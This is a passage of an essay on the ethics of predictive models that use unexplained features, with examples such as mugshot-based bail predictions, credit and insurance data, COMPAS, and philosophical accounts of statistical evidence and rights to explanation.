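Studies of faces come closer to examining features that people have no name for, but they are weaker evidence that such features improve decisions. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be rearrested. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) used 51,751 cases from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, to train and test models that predicted the judge's decision.

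A model given the charge, criminal record, age, sex and mugshot had an AUC of 0.780. A model given only the pixels of the mugshot had an AUC of 0.625, which is 45 percent of the way from guessing (0.5) to the full model. By another common measure, the face accounted for 27 percent of what the full model could predict. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the least favourable mugshots 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the most favourable. The jailing rates for people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes differed by only 4.8 points.

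Race, skin tone, age, sex, apparent trustworthiness and similar traits explained only 22.3 percent of the variation in the photo model's predictions, even when combined with people's own guesses about whom a judge would jail. To find out what else the model was using, Ludwig and Mullainathan generated pairs of artificial faces that were as alike as possible except that the model predicted jail more strongly for one of them. They paid people to guess which one. Participants' accuracy started modestly above chance and rose to nearly 70 percent. When asked what the difference was, many said one face looked tidier. The researchers then made new pairs that did not differ in grooming, and participants named a second feature, a wider or puffier face. Judges released well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants more often. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known of either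 pattern.

The model predicts what judges do, not what defendants do, so these results do not show that a court should look at faces. The judges might still have been using appearance as a sensible clue to risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan tested this and found that the photo score did predict rearrest among released defendants, with a coefficient of 0.61, but the coefficient would have had to be 1.14 to justify the judges' reaction to faces. Nobody can observe what the jailed defendants would have done, but to close the gap, the link between face and rearrest would have to be nearly five times as strong among them as among those released. Even 0.61 may be too high, because police decide whom to arrest and may react to the same faces. The researchers tentatively concluded that the judges were making a mistake.

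Human judges also seem to rely on features that they would not cite in court, such as a defendant's unkempt appearance. Ludwig and Mullainathan do not claim to have proved that appearance causes the decisions, but in a laboratory experiment, people who played the judge were more likely to jail a defendant when the researchers had randomly altered the photograph to make the defendant look less groomed or less heavy.

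A study of hiring, *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2025), has a similar difficulty. It used a neural network to estimate five personality traits, including extraversion and conscientiousness, from photographs of 96,909 people with degrees from leading American business schools. The network learned from photographs of people who had also filled in a personality questionnaire. Its estimates correlated with the questionnaires at between 0.14 and 0.36, so they captured between 2 and 13 percent of the variation in how people described themselves.

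Guenzel and colleagues ranked graduates by the mix of traits associated with higher pay. In their first jobs, men in the top fifth earned 8.4 percent more than men in the bottom fifth, and for women the gap was 11.8 percent. After controls for attractiveness, race, age, photograph quality and school, the gaps were 4.3 percent for men and 4.7 percent for women. In the same population, white men earned 3.5 percent more than Black men, and white women earned 7.3 percent more than Black women. The traits are therefore not negligible, although most of the variation in careers remained unexplained.

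The researchers used a data company's estimates of pay, based on employer, position, location and seniority, so the gaps show who got into better-paid posts, which is partly up to recruiters. A photo score could predict this because it detects personality, or because it detects the kind of face that recruiters like. Controlling for attractiveness removes only one such preference. In a later version, Guenzel and colleagues (2026) report that graduates move into occupations that value their traits and earn more when their traits and occupation match. That is consistent with the score measuring personality, but also with recruiters in each occupation favouring a certain look. If recruiters' preferences explain the results, an employer who adopted the score would be automating an existing prejudice.

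### Small gains from more inputs

Two older studies suggest that extra inputs may add little. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. They also found that a simple formula with two features nearly matched the program, which they described as having 137. The two features were age and number of prior convictions, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

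The company behind COMPAS, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items describe a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score. The criminal-justice researchers Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues also published a rejoinder to what they saw as an attack on statistical prediction in general. If equivant is right, nobody can conclude that some 135 extra features added nothing. But the objection does not help COMPAS much, because a court could still have done about as well with two facts that every judge already has.

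In the other study, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020), 160 teams used many methods to predict six life outcomes from rich data on children followed from birth. The best predictions were not very accurate and only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model. The size of the errors depended strongly on which family a team was predicting and only weakly on the technique.

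Both results predate today's models, which may get more out of the same records. But if 160 teams with different techniques mostly went wrong about the same families, the records probably lacked the information that mattered, and a better algorithm cannot supply that. Salganik and colleagues limited their conclusion to "some settings", which may not include the furniture shop's. The shop was predicting whether somebody would pay a bill within a few months, and its ten traces were nearly independent of the score it already had. COMPAS and the two-feature formula both relied on ordinary facts about defendants, so we can't infer from their similar performance how much a new kind of information would add.

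### Do critics ask more of machines than of people?

If judges respond to grooming without knowing it, it may seem unfair to demand that models use only features people can explain. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold automated decisions to "an unrealistically high standard", possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. The mugshot study supports their view of human decision-makers. Ludwig and Mullainathan also cite earlier research in which judges' decisions varied with the weather and with whether the judge's favourite football team had lost.

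Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, divides that argument into two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. Hill rejects the second premise, and there are good reasons to reject it even if one accepts the first. One model may decide every case in a state and repeat its mistake in all of them, while different judges make different mistakes. Transparency may also be easier to get from a model. Researchers can run the same case through it a thousand times, changing one detail each time, as Ludwig and Mullainathan did with faces, but no court would let them test a sitting judge this way. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard and describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet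 the higher standard.

The double-standard argument is strongest against someone who prefers a judge to a model only because judges give reasons, since those may not be the real reasons for their decisions. It is a poor argument for letting a model use faces. If judges are wrong to react to a defendant's appearance, a model that copies them will be wrong too, and a model that never receives the photograph might do better than both.

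### Why test accuracy overstates the gain

Even a model that clearly beats people on a test may not lead to better decisions. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "predictive optimization" for systems that predict an individual's future with machine learning and base a decision on the prediction. Developers sell such systems as accurate, fair and efficient. The paper argues that recurring flaws cancel these benefits and that technical changes rarely repair them. The journal version, which draws on a review of 387 reports, articles and other material, concludes that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms".

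One flaw is that a good prediction may not show what to do. Suppose a job centre has 100 training places and two groups of 100 jobseekers. In the first group, 80 people would stay unemployed without training and 78 with it. In the second, the numbers are 40 and 20. If the centre uses an accurate model to give the places to those most likely to stay unemployed, they go to the first group and help two people, when they would have helped 20 in the second. A more accurate model would only pick out the first group more reliably. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), whose many authors include all four of these critics, discusses this gap between predicting an outcome and changing it.

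Another flaw is that the target may not be what the decision-maker cares about. Courts care about crime but have data on arrests, and employers care about good work but may have data only on pay. A model can get a high AUC on the recorded target by learning the habits of the police officers or recruiters who produced it.

Test records also leave people out. Ludwig and Mullainathan could observe rearrests only among defendants whom judges had released, and Berg and colleagues could observe unpaid invoices only among customers whom the shop had allowed to pay by invoice. The measured accuracy may not hold for the people whom earlier decision-makers turned away, whose treatment a new rule is most likely to change. People may also adapt to the rule. Berg and colleagues suggest that a person's online traces could become the "digital equivalent of the expensive suit" that people once wore to the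 bank. They found no sign of this during their study, but few customers can have known that the shop was tracking when they placed their orders.

The furniture shop is still a hard case for the critics. An unpaid invoice is almost exactly what a shop wants to avoid, refusing to send goods on credit does avoid it, and defaults fell after the shop changed its rule. But the study did not measure how the change affected customers who lost the option to pay later because of an odd email address or a late order. Wang and colleagues would presume every such system illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids the flaws. The shop could at least point to its default rates. Guenzel and colleagues have no comparable evidence for hiring by photograph, because they calculated their scores after employers had chosen whom to hire.

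## Is it wrong to judge a person by a correlation that nobody can explain?

The German furniture shop could show that its new rule reduced defaults, but a customer who pays every bill on time and orders at midnight may still feel wronged by it. Philosophers and lawyers have developed several versions of this complaint, and most of them apply just as well to age, sex or credit history. A critic of unfamiliar features therefore has to explain why they are worse than the statistics that insurers and lenders have used for decades.

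### Bare statistics and verdicts

In a British or American civil case, the plaintiff generally has to show only that a claim is more likely than not. Blome-Tillmann's *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* describes a puzzle about this standard that goes back to the philosopher Jonathan Cohen. The organisers of a rodeo count 1,000 people in the seats, but only 300 paid. They issued no tickets, so nobody can prove payment with a stub. They pick John at random from the crowd and sue him for gatecrashing.

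- Chance that John gatecrashed: 700 / 1,000 = 70%
- Chance that the standard requires: more than 50%

A court would still find for John, but it would find against him if a police officer testified to seeing him climb the fence, even if that testimony also made his guilt only 70 percent likely. If the head count were enough, the organisers could sue all 1,000 people and win every time, including against the 300 who paid. The philosopher Ross notes that psychologists have also found this reluctance to rely on such statistics alone among non-lawyers, and call it the Wells effect.

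Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, used causes to explain how individualized evidence differs from statistics. In her main example, a taxi makes Mrs Smith crash at night. She can't see its colour, but Red Cab runs six out of ten taxis in town. A witness who thought the taxi looked red would add something that the fleet figures lack, because the taxi's being red would explain why it looked red. The evidence can also be something that explains the accident, such as a drunken party that Red Cab had just given its drivers. Or one cause may explain both the evidence and the accident, as when a driver's drunkenness makes him cause the crash and then hit a parked car with his red taxi four blocks further on.

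Thomson argued that a jury relying on fleet figures alone is merely lucky if its verdict is true, whereas a causal connection would guarantee that it is true. The higher the stakes, the surer the jury must be that it has this guarantee, so a criminal court needs to be surer than a civil one. She did not claim that causally connected evidence is more reliable, and she accepted that eyewitnesses can be less reliable than statistics. She also accepted some statistical evidence. If the racial make-up of an employer's workforce differs widely from that of the local population, this suggests an intention to discriminate, which would explain both the figures and the rejection of a particular applicant.

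Thomson's account comes close to singling out unfamiliar features. Speeding tickets would probably pass her test, because recklessness can cause both tickets and crashes. Using a Hotmail address and having accidents may also share a cause, but Admiral did not identify one. Thomson would want a jury to be reasonably sure of a particular connection before it held anyone liable, though by the same reasoning an insurer that adds about £31 to a bill might not need to be as sure.

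Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, proposed a different test. They call a belief sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it if it were false. Suppose two people each correctly believe that their lottery ticket has lost, one from the odds alone and the other from reading the winning numbers in a newspaper. Even if each has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, only the second seems to know. If that ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its number, but the odds would have been the same either way. The head count at the rodeo is like the odds, because if John had paid, the court would have had almost the same figures and would still have found against him.

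Yet Enoch and colleagues do not think courts should value knowledge for its own sake. They ask readers whether they would rather have their children live under criminal courts that convict only on evidence that can support knowledge, or under courts that convict fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues would choose the second, and they call choosing the first a kind of fetishism.

They think the law should focus on incentives, an argument they adapt from Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence. Suppose John knows that 98 percent of the crowd are gatecrashers and that a court will convict on that basis. He will face punishment whether or not he buys a ticket, so he might as well climb the fence. If the evidence depended on what he does, he would have a reason to buy one.

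The incentive argument favours features that respond to conduct. The email surcharge does badly on this test, since a Hotmail user pays it however carefully he drives, but so do surcharges for age, sex and postcode. An unnamed feature could do better than any of these if, for example, a device in the car detected a pattern of braking that nobody could describe but that faded as the driver became more careful.

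Blome-Tillmann offers counterexamples to the sensitivity account. Sarah usually watches the match in a pub, but one day she sees people gatecrashing the stadium and joins in. The evidence against her is a photograph of her inside and the fact that 70 percent of the crowd gatecrashed. If she had not gatecrashed, she would have been in the pub and nobody would have sued her. The court's belief is therefore sensitive, although the evidence seems no better than the evidence against John. In another example, Hannah climbs the fence first and a crowd copies her, so her own act produces the statistics that the organisers use against her. This case also seems to be a problem for Thomson's account, because the evidence is now causally linked to what Hannah did but still looks too weak.

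Blome-Tillmann adds that a false belief can never be sensitive. If courts needed sensitive beliefs, they would break the rules of proof every time they convicted an innocent person. But courts sometimes convict innocent people without breaking those rules, because the evidence is strong but misleading. He concludes that neither causation nor sensitivity solves the puzzle. Michael Pardo has argued that the law needs safety instead: roughly, that the belief could not easily have been false. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, defended their account against Pardo and repeated their doubts about basing legal policy on theories of knowledge. The later *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* again stresses that the case rests on incentives.

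The incentive argument still holds fairly well in Sarah's case. If a court convicted on such statistics, she would have a reason to stay in the pub, but no reason to buy a ticket if she went to the stadium.

Even if one of these accounts is right, it may not apply far beyond the courtroom. A court that finds against John declares that he did something, whereas an insurer that charges him more claims only that drivers like him cost more on average, which can be true even if he never has an accident. Enoch and colleagues allow that some decisions about allocating resources raise no suspicion of statistics. Jailing a defendant before trial is a harder case. The judge is making a prediction, but a defendant who would have done no harm still loses weeks or months of freedom. The puzzle is therefore a reason for courts to distrust all bare statistics, familiar or not, but much less of a reason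 for insurers to do so.

### Treating people as individuals

Someone who never committed a crime or missed a payment may object to a decision based on what similar people did. *Differences that Make a Difference* gives the example of an ambitious young woman who has never considered leaving work to raise children. She may say "Don't judge me by my group!" to an employer who has seen the averages for women.

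This demand must allow some generalising. Doctors generalise when they ask a patient's age, and so does anyone who avoids a sandwich shop with a bad record. Two philosophers have tried to say what the demand could mean, and their answers have nearly opposite implications for unfamiliar features.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen holds that we treat people as individuals if we consider all the relevant information reasonably available, statistical or not. By that standard, the furniture shop treated its customers more as individuals once it added the ten digital traces to the credit-bureau score, because it could tell apart two people with the same score. The objection then supports using unfamiliar features, at least if they are real and the decision-maker can get them without prying.

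Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, also holds that the demand is compatible with generalisation, but bases the demand on respect for autonomy. Roughly, a decision-maker should give reasonable weight to evidence of how people have shaped their own lives, and should treat their future choices as theirs to make. *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* develops this idea into a test of whether a government wrongs people when it classifies them by race.

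A lender who ignored ten years of punctual repayments because of an email domain would fail Eidelson's test, but one who considered both might pass. The test is harder to apply to unnamed features, because nobody can tell whether they reflect a person's choices. For example, before Ludwig and Mullainathan named two of the features used by the model that predicted jail from mugshots, nobody could have known that one was grooming, which people partly choose, and the other was the width of the face, which they mostly don't.

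Because of that difficulty, a decision-maker who accepts Eidelson's account cannot check whether a decision based on an unnamed feature is disrespectful, whereas an employer who uses sex or age at least knows what the feature is. The difficulty doesn't prove that such a decision is disrespectful.

### Features that people do not control

A related objection is that people should not suffer for things outside their control. Taken strictly, it would rule out much of ordinary insurance, because premiums often depend on age and address. Young drivers can't change their age, and few people can move house to get a cheaper policy.

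The email domain is easy to change by comparison, since anyone can open a new account for free. But people can only use this control if they know what counts. A customer who doesn't know that the shop considers the time of an order has no reason to shop earlier. If the shop announced the rule, customers would probably adapt to it. So a feature that is easy to change is most useful to a lender when borrowers don't know about it and therefore have the least real control.

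People also want to know how somebody came to have a feature. DeDeo (2016), in *Wrong side of the tracks*, considers a committee that awards scholarships to students likely to graduate and finds that physical fitness predicts graduation. Perhaps persistence leads some students to train hard and also to finish their degrees, which would make fitness look like a sign of character. But family wealth may instead have paid for the playgrounds and coaches that made students fit, and may also ease their path through college. Fitness would then look like a reward for having rich parents. DeDeo suspects that if squash players do unusually well in banking, this has more to do with the social groups that play squash than with any link between skill at squash and skill at trading.

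DeDeo argues that debates about fair decisions normally require an account of both which facts a committee relied on and how the candidate came to have them. Methods that identify the inputs behind a prediction provide only the first. He considers a strict rule that would presume every feature unacceptable until someone has found a causal mechanism and shown it to be ethically neutral, but he doesn't think every decision needs this. A doctor choosing transplant recipients may only need to know that two groups are prone to different complications, not why.

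So the control objection applies to any feature that people cannot choose, including the most familiar ones. An unexplained correlation adds another problem, because we can't tell whether it reflects a choice or a circumstance. The driver can change his email address, but if the address predicts accidents because it tracks age, he is still paying for his age.

### Arbitrary decisions

Many people would call the Hotmail surcharge arbitrary. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) examine what this complaint could mean and whether it has any moral force, mainly in decisions about jobs and loans.

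An arbitrary decision might be one that nobody could predict, one that follows no rule, or one that is unreasonable. Applicants have no general right to a predictable employer, although an employer who advertises certain criteria may owe it to applicants to use them. Algorithms do follow rules. If "unreasonable" means bad for society or for the applicant, then the real complaint is about those harms. The remaining possibility is that a lender acts arbitrarily by using a method that, on the evidence, serves the lender's own goals badly.

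It would be odd for a rejected borrower to complain that the bank had failed in a duty to pursue its own profits more efficiently. Creel and Hellman find no such general duty. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but does not wrong anyone by being foolish unless the employer has made a promise or has some other special duty. They make exceptions for decisions made for bad reasons, such as racial prejudice, and for settings such as criminal justice, where people have a claim to accuracy. They also think that laws requiring lenders to explain refusals serve purposes other than preventing arbitrariness.

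On Creel and Hellman's definition, a feature that reliably predicts default is not arbitrary, however strange it is. A feature is arbitrary only if it is useless for prediction, such as one that a model picked up by chance. They suggest that the non-robust features of image classifiers may be arbitrary in this sense, because of overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training data. The relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues count against this, because the features also worked on new photographs.

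Creel and Hellman do see a wrong when every institution uses the same system to make decisions. More than a third of the hundred largest American companies used the same screening firm, HireVue, according to a 2021 report they cite. If five lenders use the same system, and it wrongly refuses 20 percent of good borrowers, all five will refuse the same people.

- Five unrelated methods: 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, so all five refuse about 3 good borrowers in 10,000
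- One shared method: all five refuse 2,000 good borrowers in 10,000

Each lender makes the same number of mistakes in both cases, but in the second the same people bear all of them and cannot borrow elsewhere. Creel and Hellman argue that shutting someone out of most jobs or loans is serious enough to need a justification. Lenders have no justification if the system is arbitrary. If it works, they can point to their profits, but that may not be enough. The people shut out need not share a race or sex, so standard tests of fairness between groups can miss them.

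Breaking up a dominant supplier might not help if its competitors train on the same data. Creel and Hellman cite research showing that developers of clinical models drew mostly on patients from California, Massachusetts and New York. They recommend choosing at random among several good models. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified, including Juan and Alice. One model wrongly rejects only Juan, and another wrongly rejects only Alice. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. If each of five employers picks one of the two at random, his chance of rejection by all five falls to (1/2)⁵, or about 3 percent, and Alice's rises from zero to the same figure. The employers lose no accuracy, because each model makes one mistake in 1,000.

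Choosing among the models at random can help Juan only if they give different results for him. Creel and Hellman themselves expect models trained on the same data to share quirks, so the models may all give him the same result.

Their argument also applies to familiar features, since a widely used credit score built from ordinary facts can exclude people just as thoroughly. A new kind of feature may even reduce this exclusion. The furniture shop's traces were almost uncorrelated with the bureau score, so a lender who used them could accept some people whom every other lender refuses. But if every lender bought the same traces from the same supplier, some people could again be refused by all of them.

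### What people object to

For *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* (2021), the sociologist Barbara Kiviat surveyed 1,095 American adults, a sample designed to represent the whole adult population. Respondents rated 16 types of data from "very fair" to "very unfair", once for a car insurer that wanted to predict claims and once for a lender that wanted to predict missed repayments. Kiviat told them that the companies' statistical analysis had found every type to be predictive, so the ratings show how fair people consider data that they have been told are predictive.

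| Type of data | Fair for a car insurer | Fair for a lender |
|---|---|---|
| Accident history | about 75% | not asked |
| Speeding tickets | 75% | 33% |
| How hard a person brakes, accelerates and turns | 50% | not asked |
| Where or when a person drives | about 30% | not asked |
| Credit report or score | 36% | 68% |
| Paying rent on time | not asked | about 75% |

About three-quarters of respondents thought it unfair for an insurer to use grocery purchases, and about as many objected to a lender using race. Websites visited, social media activity and grocery purchases all ranked near the bottom for fairness, alongside race and sex. People choose what they read and buy, so a lack of control over the data does not alone explain the ratings. Respondents were split on other data. When asked about a lender using the number of addresses a person had lived at in five years, 36 percent said it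 was somewhat or very fair and 37 percent said it was unfair.

Kiviat also asked respondents to explain some of their answers. Those who called a type of data fair mostly said that it was related to the outcome. A few were satisfied with the statistical link, but far more gave a reason why the link made sense. They said, for example, that someone who pays the cable bill late will probably pay a loan late too, or that someone who is responsible with credit is probably a responsible driver. Those who called data unfair often denied that there was a logical link.

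Their main complaint, however, was that the data grouped together people who differed morally. One person may have moved house to escape debts, and another because of a military posting. Respondents objected to data on late-night driving for the same reason. One wrote, "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer." Many pointed to things outside a person's control, such as medical bills that damage a credit score or an ex-spouse who pays for childcare late. They seldom raised this objection to data on hard braking, so Kiviat concludes that people object to grouping the wrong people together, not to grouping itself.

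An insurer could answer this complaint by collecting more data, perhaps proof of night drivers' shifts, although that would intrude further into their lives. But when a feature has no name, nobody can say which different kinds of people it groups together, so the insurer would not know what to ask.

The survey is weaker evidence about the data that people liked least. Kiviat asked people to explain only their ratings of past addresses, credit scores, two kinds of driving data and three kinds of bill, not their ratings of grocery purchases or websites. She infers that people could think of no story connecting groceries with car accidents, which is plausible, but some may have wanted to keep their shopping private. The survey also didn't ask about any unnamed features.

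Legislators seem to reason in much the same way. Kiviat's *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019) examined policymakers' resistance to the use of credit scores in car insurance. The policymakers did not think that predictive accuracy was enough to justify using the scores. They objected when the scores drew distinctions that did not match their ideas of good and bad behaviour, and when a poor score probably resulted from something that was not the driver's fault. To accept the practice, they wanted a causal explanation that they found palatable, and some insurance regulators demand the same.

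### From disapproval to legitimacy

None of this settles whether insurers and lenders are entitled to use such data. As Stone and Mittelstadt's Enron example showed, the public can approve of an institution that doesn't deserve it, and can presumably disapprove of one that deserves approval. Moral opinion also changes. Kiviat points out that people once defended paying married men more by saying they had families to support.

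Public approval also depends on explanations that may be false. When statistics failed to persuade policymakers, the insurance industry repeatedly told them that credit scores were a sign of personal responsibility. Respondents in the survey offered similar explanations themselves, and nobody checked whether they were true. If insurers could convince people that tidy grocery shopping is a sign of careful driving, approval would probably rise even if the real reason for the correlation were income.

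Still, people's reasons deserve more weight than their ratings. Without prompting from philosophers, respondents asked for the kind of causal link that Thomson wanted and raised the control objection. Their agreement doesn't prove those arguments correct, but it suggests that their appeal isn't limited to lawyers. Companies can also learn from these responses which practices they will have to defend. Public opinion has a more direct role when an elected legislature decides which data insurers may use, because voters are entitled to a say in the rules of a market even if they can't estimate risk well. Some researchers have gone further and used surveys to choose a model's inputs.

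Kiviat did not tell respondents how companies would collect the data or who would pay more. People who called grocery data unfair might have changed their minds if they had learned that it would help borrowers with no credit history get loans. Those who approved of credit scores might also have reconsidered if they had seen how the scores affect different racial groups. She leaves both questions to later research.

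## Are people owed reasons they can understand?

Most of Kiviat's respondents who called a type of data fair could think of a reason why it predicted accidents or missed payments. But a company isn't obliged to supply such a reason just because people want one. Several philosophers argue that decision-makers do have a duty to explain themselves, but they start from different premises and require different kinds of explanation.

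### One refusal, three answers

Suppose that Lena, a nurse, applies for a loan at three in the morning, after a late shift. The lender's model turns her down, although it would have accepted the same application at noon. When she asks why, the lender could do any of three things:

- name the feature, by telling her that applying at night lowered her score
- explain the link, by telling her why people who apply at night repay less often
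- justify the procedure, by showing how it built and tested the model, how the model compares with older methods, and how refused applicants can appeal

If the lender only names the feature, Lena can apply again at noon, but she can't tell whether the hour is sensible to consider. If it explains that night applicants tend to act on impulse, she can object that she was awake because of her job. But the lender may be unable to explain the link, just as Berg and colleagues could not explain why the furniture shop's night-time customers defaulted more often. The lender could still justify its procedure, even if the model had used an unnamed feature, such as a pattern in a recording of Lena's voice.

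A lender may also be able to name a feature and explain its link to default without justifying its use. If people from one district default more often because local employers refuse to hire them, that explanation makes the lender's decision to deny them loans look worse.

### Reasons that everyone could accept

Binns (2018), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, assumes that those who use automated systems must justify the results to the people affected. Binns also assumes that reasonable people will always disagree about how much an algorithm's output proves and whether it is right to act on it. A lender may think a reliable correlation justifies refusing a loan, while Lena may think no correlation does. Binns addresses such disagreements through public reason, the democratic ideal that rules binding everyone need a justification that all reasonable people could accept, whatever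 else they disagree about. The lender would then have to defend its system by shared principles and not just by its own faith in data.

This argument requires the lender to justify its procedure, but it doesn't require every feature to make sense. Lena and the lender might both accept that lenders may use whichever method makes the fewest mistakes, as long as it doesn't put some groups at an unfair disadvantage and refused applicants can appeal. The lender could then point to its test results, even if nobody knew why the hour mattered.

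But people may also disagree about whether accuracy is a good enough reason. Most of Kiviat's respondents objected to an insurer's use of grocery purchases even after she told them that the data were predictive. Public reason depends on what reasonable people could accept, so a survey of what people do accept can't refute the lender. It does suggest that the lender needs to argue that accuracy is a good enough reason and can't assume that everyone agrees.

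A narrower argument applies only to public authorities. It draws on the philosopher Thomas Christiano's view that citizens have an interest both in the state treating them as equals and in being able to see that it does. Officials get their authority from laws passed by an elected legislature. Citizens can check that officials are carrying out those laws only if decisions rest on reasons that connect the law to the facts of the case and citizens can find out what those reasons are. On this view, a public decision based on an unexplained statistical pattern is not fully legitimate, even if correct.

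Suppose the tax office fines Lena because her return resembles those of people who cheated. The office has to connect the law to something she did, so it would not be enough to name the resemblance, or even to explain why such people cheat. This requirement would also rule out many familiar profiles. The argument is weaker for steps that officials never explained. A border guard can't say how they match a traveller's face to a passport, so the traveller loses no reasons if software does the matching. An agency might also justify an opaque tool by publicly giving its reasons for adopting the tool and letting people appeal to an official who gives reasons.

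### Planning and speaking up

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases a moral right to explanations on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to have a say in the rules, plan so as to meet them, and challenge mistakes or unfairness. She starts from the premise that this interest is weighty wherever people cannot realistically avoid an institution that has power over them or distributes important goods. She then argues that opaque decisions threaten the interest, that explanations protect it better than other measures, and that decision-makers can provide them without too great a burden.

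Vredenburgh illustrates the need for explanations with Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013. Each application involved a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest score. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, complained to the federal agency that deals with job discrimination. Vredenburgh points out that most people without a lawyer for a father would not have complained. Similarly, an applicant who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer took the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that this inference is doubtful.

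So people need to know the rule and the main reasons for it, not just the feature. To plan, they also need to know what generally causes the outcome that the rule is meant to predict. If Lena learns that she should apply at noon, she may get the loan, but she will be no more likely to repay it. Vredenburgh prefers causal explanations partly because they discourage such gaming. For Lena, a causal explanation might be "people with less debt find it easier to repay". The lender could tell her that without mentioning the hour, but it could not explain why the hour predicts repayment unless somebody found out. Vredenburgh's argument therefore counts more strongly against using unfamiliar features than Binns's does, because it requires an explanation of how the feature is linked to the outcome.

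Vredenburgh considers the objection that a short explanation will be too crude to help, while a personal one will cost too much. She answers that decision-makers can describe their rules in general terms and that people should have free experts to help them, like the caseworkers who used to tell welfare claimants in Indiana which document or signature was missing. Her example of a useful general description is the Australian government's system for detecting overpaid benefits, which spread each person's annual income evenly over the year. Consider a fruit picker who earned A$26,000 in six months, then had no work and claimed benefits:

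- Income the system assumed for each fortnight: 26,000 / 26 = A$1,000
- Income in each fortnight on benefits: A$0

After campaigners publicised the averaging method, people could challenge their debts without an explanation of their own cases, because anyone can understand averaging. Nobody could publicise a rule made of unnamed features in the same way.

Vredenburgh would allow some opaque models, since an accurate one may distribute benefits more fairly. But when a high-stakes decision imposes a harm or withholds an entitlement, she would rule out opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to meet the rules. For benefits, a more abstract explanation may do, as long as no applicant understands the criteria better than others. She treats credit as an entitlement and considers a single loan decision more serious than a single job application, so Lena has a stronger claim to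 a personal explanation than a rejected jobseeker does. Her claim would be weaker if lenders used many different models, because one refusal would then matter less.

The right is also hard to satisfy when nobody can write down the criteria in advance. An editor may recognise a good novel without being able to give reasons that others could check, and would probably choose worse novels if they had to rely only on such reasons. A lender that uses machine learning to discover what predicts default has a similar problem.

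### Rules that people could endorse

Washington, DC, scored its teachers with a system called IMPACT. In 2010 the city fired those with roughly the lowest 2 percent of scores, and in 2011 about the lowest 5 percent. A large part of the score was an estimate of how much each teacher had improved pupils' annual test results. The American Statistical Association has warned that, in most studies, teachers account for only about 1 to 14 percent of the variation in test scores. One teacher, Alyson Perschke, did so well in classroom observations that evaluators asked to film her as a model for others, but the test-based estimate lowered her overall score to average.

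Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?*, argue that the city wronged its teachers. They assume that people can form their own values and cooperate with others on fair terms. They argue that respecting this capacity means treating people only in ways allowed by principles that everyone affected could reasonably endorse. An institution may therefore use an algorithm only if such principles allow it. To judge this, they consider how reliable the system is, whether it measures things people are responsible for, how much is at stake, and whether it burdens some people arbitrarily or unjustifiably, or adds to a disadvantage they already have.

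Teachers could endorse a system without understanding its formula. They might even accept an unreliable score if no one else saw it and it wasn't used to fire them. By the same reasoning, customers of the furniture shop might accept an unexplained rule that makes them pay now instead of later, but defendants should be much more reluctant to accept one that keeps them in jail.

The test is harder to apply to an unnamed feature when the stakes are high. Rubel and colleagues imagine two teachers with poor scores, one because she set unsuitable work and the other because her classroom has no air conditioning. Only the first is responsible for her score. If a model gave both low scores because of a pattern nobody could describe, neither could tell whether she had grounds for complaint. Justifying the procedure would require at least naming the feature, and probably also knowing how people come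 to have it.

Rubel and colleagues are not entirely consistent about responsibility. They object that the risk program COMPAS asks about things defendants don't control, such as whether their parents separated, although its developer, equivant, says most of the questions don't affect the risk score. But they accept the program's use of gender, which defendants don't control either, because leaving it out could exaggerate women's risk. So even on their account, accuracy can sometimes justify using a feature that people don't control.

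### Explanations for the whole community

The arguments so far mostly concern what a decision-maker owes to the person affected. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, thinks that decision-makers owe explanations mainly to the political community. He argues that power over others is generally permissible only if those who hold it follow proper procedures and have the community's authorisation, and that neither condition can be met if the community can't check whether it is. He imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 1,000 litter constables at random, notifies only them and keeps no record. A constable who orders someone to pick up litter can't prove that they have the right to do so, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority.

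It follows that people who use algorithms to exercise power must be able to explain them well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to judge whether they are using that power legitimately. They may explain the system as a whole instead of every decision. The lender might therefore owe Lena no personal answer, provided the public could find out how it decides.

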